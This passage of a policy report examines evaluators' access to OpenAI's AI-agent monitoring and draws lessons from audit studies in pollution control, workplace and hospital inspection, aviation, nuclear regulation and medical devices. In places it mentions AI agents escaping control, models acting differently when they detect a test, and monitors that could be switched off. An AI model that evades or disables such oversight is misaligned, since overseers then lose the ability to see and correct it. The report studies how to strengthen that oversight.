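| METR and Redwood on the monitors, July and August | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed |
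| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, August | Three people on the premises for six days | METR stated whether redactions had removed anything important |
| Apollo's assessment, agreed in November | Selected models, code, data and staff | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to stay out, and Apollo can explain the effect |

METR (2026) disclosed the June approval condition at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The approval may not have changed the text, but readers can't tell whether it did. An evaluator who expects to need approval may also write more cautiously from the start.

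For the July and August exercise, the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They said they had not designed the pilot to give the public full information about the monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They expected future evaluations to be more open. Developers also have a good reason to keep some details private. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses from its public August report to keep them out of search engines and the data that trains future models. Publishing the number, severity and age of the faults would tell the public a good deal without helping an agent exploit them.

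METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. In online discussion of the report, some readers still found the limits on the investigation surprising. Another reader replied that OpenAI had planned for two days on site, then invited the team back twice when the first data proved insufficient. So OpenAI was willing to give more access, but the investigators could get it only if OpenAI agreed.

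Apollo's terms give its findings the strongest protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what OpenAI employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. Even so, Apollo may be unable to publish an employee's account of a fault that left no record.

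### The White House accord and state laws

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside assessment, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord and left out Altman's earlier promise. He therefore thinks the company may be retreating to the weaker of its two commitments, though he hopes it will use the pilot as a step towards full access.

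State laws such as Illinois's SB 315 and a California law on AI auditors could make outside checks less dependent on a developer's goodwill. How much they achieve will depend on details that the voluntary agreements have left largely to the developer, especially who chooses the auditor, who can limit its access and what it must publish. New York City's hiring law left much of this to employers, and few of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit.

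California has also sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These claims have not gone to trial. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including some that the company's invited evaluators may not have seen.

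## Field studies of audits and automatic measurement in other industries

Laws on AI audits have to settle who chooses the auditor, who pays and how often checks take place. Researchers have not yet done field studies comparing these choices among AI developers. Economists have compared them for factories, air-quality monitors, workplaces, hospitals and restaurants, either by running an experiment or by studying a rule that happened to create a natural one. The best of these studies used a second measurement that the audited party did not control, so the economists could identify false reports.

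### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

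Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test another arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put a random half of the plants into a scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
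2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically within two weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants that still hired their own auditors, without telling the auditors to expect it. The figures for airborne particles show what the auditors had been doing:

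| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditors, 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'. If the factories had been aiming to finish just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

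The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but about five in every 100 readings were still falsely reported as compliant. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading when the central fund paid it than when the factory did.

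Pollution also fell, but by less than the change in reporting might suggest. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the scheme. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the limit was 30. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated difference came from a few very dirty plants outside the scheme. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell by nearly half, to 0.11 standard deviations.

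The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants were the most likely to face severe action if an audit reported their pollution accurately. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the Board was likely to act on them.

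The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts need one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite occasional re-checks, and if nobody re-checked, auditors could take the higher fee and still misreport. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but it began at the same time for every plant in the scheme. Two years is also too short to know whether auditors would eventually collude with the people re-checking them.

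The scheme did not address missing audits. In both groups, around 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, and changing who pays the auditor wouldn't fix it.

### Replacing the reporter with an instrument

In Gujarat a person still wrote down each reading, a step China tried to remove when it began automating its air-quality monitoring stations in 2014. Until then, the central government had relied on local officials for the data. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution immediately before and after each station was automated. The changeovers fell on different days in different cities, so a jump that coincided with them is unlikely to reflect a change in the weather. According to the American Economic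 Association, the researchers worked out the dates from news reports and covered 654 stations in 123 cities.

Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The estimated change was a rise in over 70% of cities, and 33 of those rises were statistically significant, according to the American Economic Association. The number of cities that reported falsely could be higher than 33, because pollution varies so much from day to day that a moderate amount of false reporting in one city can easily fail a significance test. The pattern across all the cities is much harder to explain by chance.

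The jump in reported pollution reflects everything that changed on the day, including the equipment. If the new machines read higher than the old ones, part of the jump would come from that difference rather than from more honest reporting. People responded to the new figures by searching online more often for face masks and air filters, and Greenstone and colleagues conclude from this that the earlier reports had probably led residents to protect themselves too little.

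Automation made it harder to alter a reading, but someone still had to run the stations. China's central government later selected outside firms to do this work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of that reform, found that a firm's assignment to a city was unrelated to the city's economy or environment, much like the random assignment in Gujarat, and that firms did not run stations in their home cities. Yet the study also reports that local governments then bought more from the firm that ran their monitors, and that pollution readings dropped around the time they signed the contracts. The extra purchases came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion, and the reform had no such effect where leaders were 58 or older.

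The age pattern suggests that officials were buying goodwill, though some of the drop could be genuine if the purchases themselves helped to clean the air. Paying auditors from a central fund stops clients from paying for their own audits, but not from rewarding auditors in other ways. An AI developer that cannot choose its assessor could still offer the same organisation a consulting contract or a large grant of free computing.

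Accurate instruments can also miss pollution if they are switched off. In the United States, local agencies run many of the monitors that determine whether their own area meets federal limits. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. They began with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected had been deliberately shut down during a traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

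The timing alone doesn't prove intent, since the conditions that produce bad air might also make equipment fail. Either way, a coverage figure needs a second number showing when the gaps occurred, because a monitor that runs 95% of the time can miss most of what matters if the other 5% falls on the worst days. OpenAI's monitoring system had settings that could switch it off for new agents, and an overall percentage would not show whether anyone had used them when monitoring mattered most.

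### Watched and unwatched days

The theory of inspection predicts that people who know when they will be inspected will behave well on those days. US air regulation provides an unusually clear test of this. Many monitoring sites collect particles on a filter that someone has to fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many of these sites sample only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance.

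Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites on every day from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Monitored and unmonitored days should have been alike on average, because a six-day cycle does not line up with the working week and should be unrelated to the weather.

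Several further comparisons make the monitoring schedule the most likely cause:

| Sites | Difference between scheduled days and other days |
|---|---|
| Sampled every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Sampled every third day | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Sampled every day | None detected |
| Measured hazardous pollutants without a legal limit | None detected |
| Formerly sampled every sixth day, after the monitor closed | None detected |

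When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. People had therefore been reducing pollution on monitored days, not just moving it to the rest of the week.

An average gap of 1.6% would rarely affect whether a county met the limit. But the gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted and applied equally at ground level, an average based only on the monitored days would be about 5.5% too low. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would report 14.6 and pass a limit of 15.

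Local governments probably contributed to this. They issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That is about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product factories. These factories typically run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift work between days more easily than a power station can. This is only a correlation, and Zou did not identify any particular factory that shifted its work.

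The satellite data are imperfect because the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air over a square ten kilometres wide. These limitations are the same on every day of the cycle, so they are more likely to obscure a gap between days than to create one.

Zou doubts that random sampling dates, the textbook remedy, would work well here, because staff need notice to prepare the filters and a local government that knows the dates may pass them on. He favours more frequent sampling and, eventually, continuous instruments. His results for daily sites support this, although he warns that people can still exploit a three-day schedule in some places.

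### Whether inspections prevent harm

An inspection can produce an accurate report without making anyone safer. California's workplace safety regulator selects some workplaces for inspection at random, so researchers could measure how inspections affect injuries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

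Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that randomly inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or a firm's chance of survival. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened. Injuries at such places often fall afterwards even without an inspection, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

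Harvard's summary of the study (2012) describes the sample as single-plant firms, so a large company with many sites might respond differently. The injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, so they omit injuries for which nobody filed a claim. The true benefit was larger than 9% if inspections encouraged workers to claim more often, and smaller if they made managers discourage claims. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fixing particular hazards from the effect of fearing a fine.

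Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied what happens while inspectors are in the building. The Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, sends a team for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. The study compared patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted in other weeks. According to Healthcare Dive, it covered 1.7 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

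Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where 5.93% died compared with 6.41% in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients narrowed the difference in those hospitals to 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. Hospitals did not admit fewer patients during inspection weeks or discharge them sooner.

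The researchers suggest that staff paid closer attention during inspections, but according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, they accept that identifying what staff did differently would take further analysis. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, called an inspection "an enormous fire drill", and the team had thought it possible that the distraction would harm patients. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) reports a small reduction in complications after surgery but no change in pressure ulcers or nonfatal cardiac arrests. Healthcare Dive repeats an estimate that the same vigilance all year would prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals, which assumes that staff could sustain it for that long.

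The inspection date was a surprise, but everyone knew once the team arrived. The inspectors therefore saw a slightly safer hospital than patients usually get, much as the EPA's filters collected slightly cleaner air than usual. Holding pollution down one day in six mainly distorted the measurements, whereas the inspectors' presence probably saved some patients' lives, regardless of what the inspectors later wrote. In California, the benefit lasted beyond the visit, perhaps because a guard on a machine, unlike extra attention, stays in place after the inspector leaves.

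### Inspectors whose standards shift

Inspectors are less consistent than this section has so far assumed. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analyzed records of thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations when the place they had visited just before had been in poor condition or had been getting worse. A bad previous visit had a larger effect than a good one.

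Food safety inspectors also cited fewer violations as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, each further inspection reduced citations by 3.2%, so the fourth kitchen of the day would get about 9% fewer than the first. The reduction was 5.1% for visits that might keep the inspector past the end of the shift.

These records come from ordinary inspections rather than an experiment, and nobody counted the true number of violations in each kitchen. An inspector who cites more violations after visiting a filthy restaurant may have become too harsh, or alert enough to notice what other inspectors miss. The second possibility fits the laboratory finding that people detect more faults when they have recently seen some. Either way, two identical restaurants can receive different reports because of where their visits fall in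 an inspector's schedule.

This variation is small compared with the effect of who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories reported about 17% of readings over the limit, while auditors in the new scheme reported about 32%. A regulator with a limited budget would probably gain more by changing how auditors are paid than by adjusting their timetables. Timetables are easy to change, though. Someone managing human audits of an AI system could shuffle the files, limit how many a person reads in a day, and give some files to two people at different hours to measure how much the hour affects their findings.

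Software does not tire, so automated monitoring applies the same standards throughout the day, but it also misses the same kinds of problems each time.

### What could carry over to AI

The Gujarat experiment depended on two competent people getting roughly the same number when they sample the same chimney. When an auditor's figures are consistently lower than the college's, we can therefore infer that the auditor is at fault. Different people can also get consistent measurements of some properties of AI systems. For example, two teams can count how often a triage model disagrees with later diagnoses, or how often a hiring tool selects men and women. Re-checking might be easier than in a factory, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model and give it to both teams, whereas a chimney's output changes between visits.

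Much AI misbehaviour has no agreed measure. Two honest assessors may read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent deceived its user or misunderstood the task, so a gap between their reports would be weak evidence that either was lenient. Paying auditors for agreement with a second team could make their reports less reliable, because each team would have a reason to guess the other's verdict instead of reporting its own. Regulators could reduce such disagreements by asking narrower questions, such as whether an agent used a password without permission, but they would then learn less about misbehaviour that nobody had defined.

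Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were auditing the plants in the study. Only a handful of organisations can currently assess a frontier AI developer from the inside, they have different specialties, and the developer still controls their access. A central fund could pay them without random assignment, but Duflo and colleagues give no evidence that central payment works alone. Their pollution results also imply that someone must be willing to punish the violations an accurate report reveals.

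The Chinese findings apply best to the parts of AI monitoring that resemble an instrument. Software can record how many sessions a monitor read, when it was off, and how long a person took to open an alert. A developer would find it harder to make those figures look better than they are if an outsider received them directly. The findings apply less well to a language model's suspicion score. Staff at an air-quality station don't decide what counts as a particle, but an AI developer picks the model, writes its instructions and sets the threshold, so automating the score can leave most of the discretion with the developer.

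The evidence on timing probably transfers more easily. Zou doubted random sampling because people have to prepare the filters, but a program can pick sessions at random after they end, when nobody can change how they went. His use of satellites also suggests checking a developer's monitoring against records the developer doesn't keep, such as a cloud provider's network logs. The same comparison could be useful for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers would need sessions that differ only in whether the model has signs that someone is watching, just as the six-day calendar gave Zou days that differed only in whether the filter was in place.

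It is less clear whether inspecting AI developers would prevent harm as inspecting Californian workplaces did. Workplace safety inspectors have a long list of known hazards and remedies, and injuries usually become apparent quickly. AI inspectors have a much shorter list, and the harms that worry them most may be too rare for a comparison of 409 firms with 409 others to show whether inspections reduce them. The hospital result could apply to a developer's staff, who might read alerts more carefully during an evaluator's visit. An evaluator embedded for months would find out whether that care lasts.

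## Oversight in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices have combined human inspection with routine measurement for decades, and all rely on companies to do some of the checking. Investigators have studied the worst failures closely, so we know a lot about what the companies' own checks showed beforehand. Successes are harder to study because there is no accident to investigate.

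### Flight data, crew reports and observers

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is one of three voluntary programmes that US airlines use to look for problems on ordinary flights, and it relies mostly on software. Recorders on the aircraft store flight measurements, sometimes more than 2,000 different ones. Software later compares them with limits set by the airline, such as a maximum descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute on approach. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a team from the airline and its pilots' group then decides whether each event the software flags is real. An aircraft that strays from the radio signal for its runway looks alarming in the data, but the crew may have been switching to a parallel runway on purpose.

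The software can also take the same readings at fixed points on every flight, whether or not anything went wrong, so the airline learns what is normal. Participants in the NIST workshops said that AI monitoring still lacks such baselines. Grouping flights by airport and aircraft type helps locate the cause of a problem. If all types of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the approach there is probably the cause, but if only one type does, the airline should look at that fleet. FOQA automates only the detection, and people at the airline decide what to change.

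The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects reports from pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and other staff. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency generally takes no enforcement action over reports the programme accepts, except in cases involving crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. This gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that no instrument recorded. A committee of company, employee and FAA representatives reviews the reports and recommends changes. The company may reject a recommendation, but the programme's manager records the refusal and the reason. Each year the committee checks whether earlier corrections worked and whether the company has undone them.

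In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit during scheduled flights and notes what the crew has to deal with and how they manage it. Most observers are pilots from the same airline. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) recommends drawing 10% to 20% of them from other airlines, because outsiders notice hazards that an airline's own staff have become "blind" to. It also recommends an audit every three years, with at least 50 observed flights for each type of aircraft.

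The three programmes differ in what they can find:

| | FOQA | ASAP | LOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The aircraft's recorders | Staff who choose to report | An observer in the cockpit |
| Timing | Continuous | Continuous | A project every three years or so |
| Good at finding | Small deviations and trends over many flights | Why people made a mistake | Mistakes that the crew corrected, shortcuts, and good practice |
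| Likely to miss | The reasons, and errors that stay within the limits | Whatever staff don't notice or don't report | Rare events |

Suppose a pilot enters the wrong altitude and the co-pilot corrects it before the aircraft moves. FOQA records a normal flight, and the pilots may not think the slip worth reporting, but a LOSA observer would note it. If half of the observed crews make the same slip, the procedure is probably at fault, whereas a slip by one crew in 20 suggests a problem with those crews. A sample of 50 flights has about a 92% chance of including an error that occurs on one flight in 20, but only about a 5% chance for an error that occurs on one flight in 1,000. FOQA is much better at finding the rarer error if it shows up in the recorded data.

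Airlines can also use findings from one programme to decide what to check with another. If crews report trouble with departures from a particular airport, LOSA observers can fly from there more often. If the observers then see many unstable approaches, the airline can change its procedure and, until the next audit, use FOQA to check whether crews follow the new one.

Airlines announce a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) at least a month ahead, and any pilot may refuse an observer, so pilots know when someone is observing them. The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will put on an "angel" performance. It tries to prevent this by building trust, promising that nobody will use the observations against an individual. Some crews probably still fly more carefully than usual, just as staff in US hospitals seem to work more carefully during inspections. LOSA has nonetheless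 spread well beyond the University of Texas, where it began. By 2018, one organisation had helped more than 80 operators make about 25,000 observations (AINonline, 2018).

FOQA has similar protections. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme against an airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The software hides the crew's identity, and only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can trace a flight to its pilots. These protections encourage candour, but the public sees less, because the FAA's order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps the information the agency receives confidential.

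An airline that runs these programmes assesses its own performance, but a poor result has few consequences for it, which is probably why the programmes produce useful data. Because the consequences are minor, the programmes also depend on airlines wanting to act on what they learn. These sources are guidance documents, not evaluations, and they do not establish what share of hazards each programme catches.

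### Boeing's employees as the FAA's representatives

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft has much more to lose from an honest finding. In the United States, the FAA delegates part of the approval work to the manufacturer's own staff. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a system the agency created in 2005, a company selects employees to check designs and tests on the agency's behalf, and it continues to pay and supervise them.

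Regulators have practical reasons to delegate. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more. The agency could not repeat all of Boeing's work, and the people who design a new system, including AI developers, usually understand it best.

The 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which acted on a single sensor's reading and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

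The fullest account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. About 1,500 Boeing employees represented the FAA, and the FAA office overseeing them had 42 to 45 staff. About 24 of those staff were engineers, or one for more than 60 representatives, and they also had their own certification work.

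Some of Boeing's representatives noticed problems. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, one of them questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA, because no rule required it. On the first of the two fatal flights, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

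The representative detected the fault, as a monitor should, but the warning went no further than the company. Under an earlier system, FAA-appointed engineers dealt directly with the agency. The new system put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to spare the agency's experts from too many enquiries. This reduced the reviewers' workload, as a filter does in an AI monitoring system, but it also added a point at which a warning could get lost.

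Boeing's interest also affected how its staff described the MCAS software. In a 2013 document, staff warned that describing MCAS as new could make certification and pilot training more demanding. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyer disputed this reading and wrote that the participants had agreed to keep the name MCAS.

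In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme told investigators that they did not consider such pressure a significant problem. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision, but it meant that Boeing had a warning about possible pressure on its own monitors more than two years before the second 737 MAX crash.

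The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General likewise found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that the representatives were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had completed the required steps could therefore have given the project a good report.

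It's hard to say how much difference less delegation would have made. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. But the panel was judging with hindsight, and the FAA's engineers were busy and sometimes inexperienced. Delegation is also common. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Nobody has counted the faults that delegated staff caught in those years.

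### The 2020 reform and the return of delegation

Congress kept the system, so manufacturers still pay the salaries of the FAA's representatives, but it tried to protect those representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that a law of December 2020 made it illegal to put undue pressure on them or to give them unrelated work that conflicts with their certification duties. The law also required manufacturers to run formal safety management systems. Two new sections of the U.S. Code introduced an approval requirement for representatives selected from January 2022 onwards and told the FAA to keep trying to minimise interference with them.

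The FAA has also withdrawn authority it had delegated to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing the final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for new 787s in 2022 because of production faults. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. They would not have revealed a fault in the design, such as the one in MCAS.

In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing. This was a sensible way to compare a company's self-assessment with a regulator's, since aircraft from one week should be much like those from the next. However, the announcement gave no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing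 them with its own inspectors, so they had good reason to be strict. The test would have been stronger if FAA inspectors had re-examined a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had passed, as engineering colleges re-checked auditors' readings in Gujarat. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit production.

The decision was at least based on a comparison. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general criticised an earlier attempt to return the authority in 2023 because it had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. That attempt stopped after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

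### How the United States monitors reactors

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines figures that plants report with the work of inspectors based there. Every quarter, each plant's operator reports performance indicators, such as how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly and how much coolant leaked. The NRC gives each indicator a colour. Green means the plant needs only routine inspection, while white, yellow and red lead to increasingly serious action.

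The NRC also stations resident inspectors at each plant, usually at least two. They walk through the plant, attend meetings and read maintenance records, and specialists join them for particular inspections. The NRC rates the significance of their findings on the same four-colour scale. It uses both the findings and the indicators to decide how closely to supervise the plant, and it can order a reactor to shut down. Operators supply much of the data, but the NRC chooses the inspectors and decides the consequences.

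The nuclear industry also reviews itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to examine each plant for about two weeks. The utilities it reviews also pay for it, but an accident at one plant can damage the whole industry, which gives the other members a reason to want an honest review. The reviewers also know the work firsthand, and INPO's ratings can affect a plant's insurance costs. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak freely, but this means the public cannot check how strict the reports are.

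### Davis-Besse's green indicators

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost coolant rapidly and had to rely on its emergency systems.

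Davis-Besse's performance indicators had been green. The indicator for coolant leaks turned white only when leakage exceeded half of the plant's legal limit, which was one gallon a minute for leaks of unknown origin. Such leakage had risen to roughly 0.1 or 0.2 gallons a minute, which was high for the plant but far below the threshold. Comparing the leakage with the plant's own history would have been more informative than comparing it with the limit.

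People at the plant had other evidence. Boric acid repeatedly clogged the air coolers inside the reactor building, and staff had to change a radiation monitor's filters unusually often because rust-coloured particles blocked them. Photographs from an inspection in 2000 showed reddish deposits on the reactor's lid. Staff explained each sign separately, often blaming a known leak from other joints. The NRC's review concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew. INPO's visits had not revealed the corrosion either.

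Like the fault in the triage model, this one persisted because no single indicator showed it clearly enough. Reporting the same indicators more often would not have helped. An inspector who considered the evidence from the filters, coolers and photographs together could have found the problem. Inspectors were on site every day and had access to some of this evidence, but that did not guarantee they would recognise its importance.

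In autumn 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators about their inspections. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, gave misleading and partly false answers about how thoroughly it had examined the lid. It later agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency. The green indicators were a separate failure, because they could be accurate without revealing the corrosion.

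The NRC had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. A regulator with the power to stop a plant may still hesitate to use it when the evidence of danger is uncertain but the cost of a shutdown is clear. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The NRC afterwards required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and gave more attention to safety culture (how seriously a plant's staff and managers treat warnings).

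### The PIP breast implants

The European Union relies on certifiers called notified bodies to assess many medical devices. National authorities approve these organisations, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. From about 2001 it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the company's quality system, and its certificate allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU.

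TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. The EU's Court of Justice noted in a 2017 judgment that the certifier had never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. PIP's staff later said they had hidden the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before the auditors came, so the auditors saw a quality system that looked sound.

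The auditors could have found the fraud simply by comparing invoices with production, because the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and found the unapproved material, which years of paid audits had missed. France then stopped the sale of the implants.

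This was fraud by the manufacturer, and nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about it. The certifier argued that it was also a victim and that its job was to assess documents and procedures. The Court of Justice agreed that the law then in force imposed no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But it held that a certifier had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The certifier's commercial interest and its narrow idea of its task would both have made it less likely to look closely, and we cannot tell how much each contributed to the failure.

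In 2013, the European Commission recommended that certifiers carry out unannounced audits and also check during them that manufacturers' purchases of important materials matched production. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory for devices that require a certifier's assessment. In addition to its regular yearly assessments, the certifier must visit without warning and test samples at least once every five years. It may not tell the manufacturer when it plans to make these visits.

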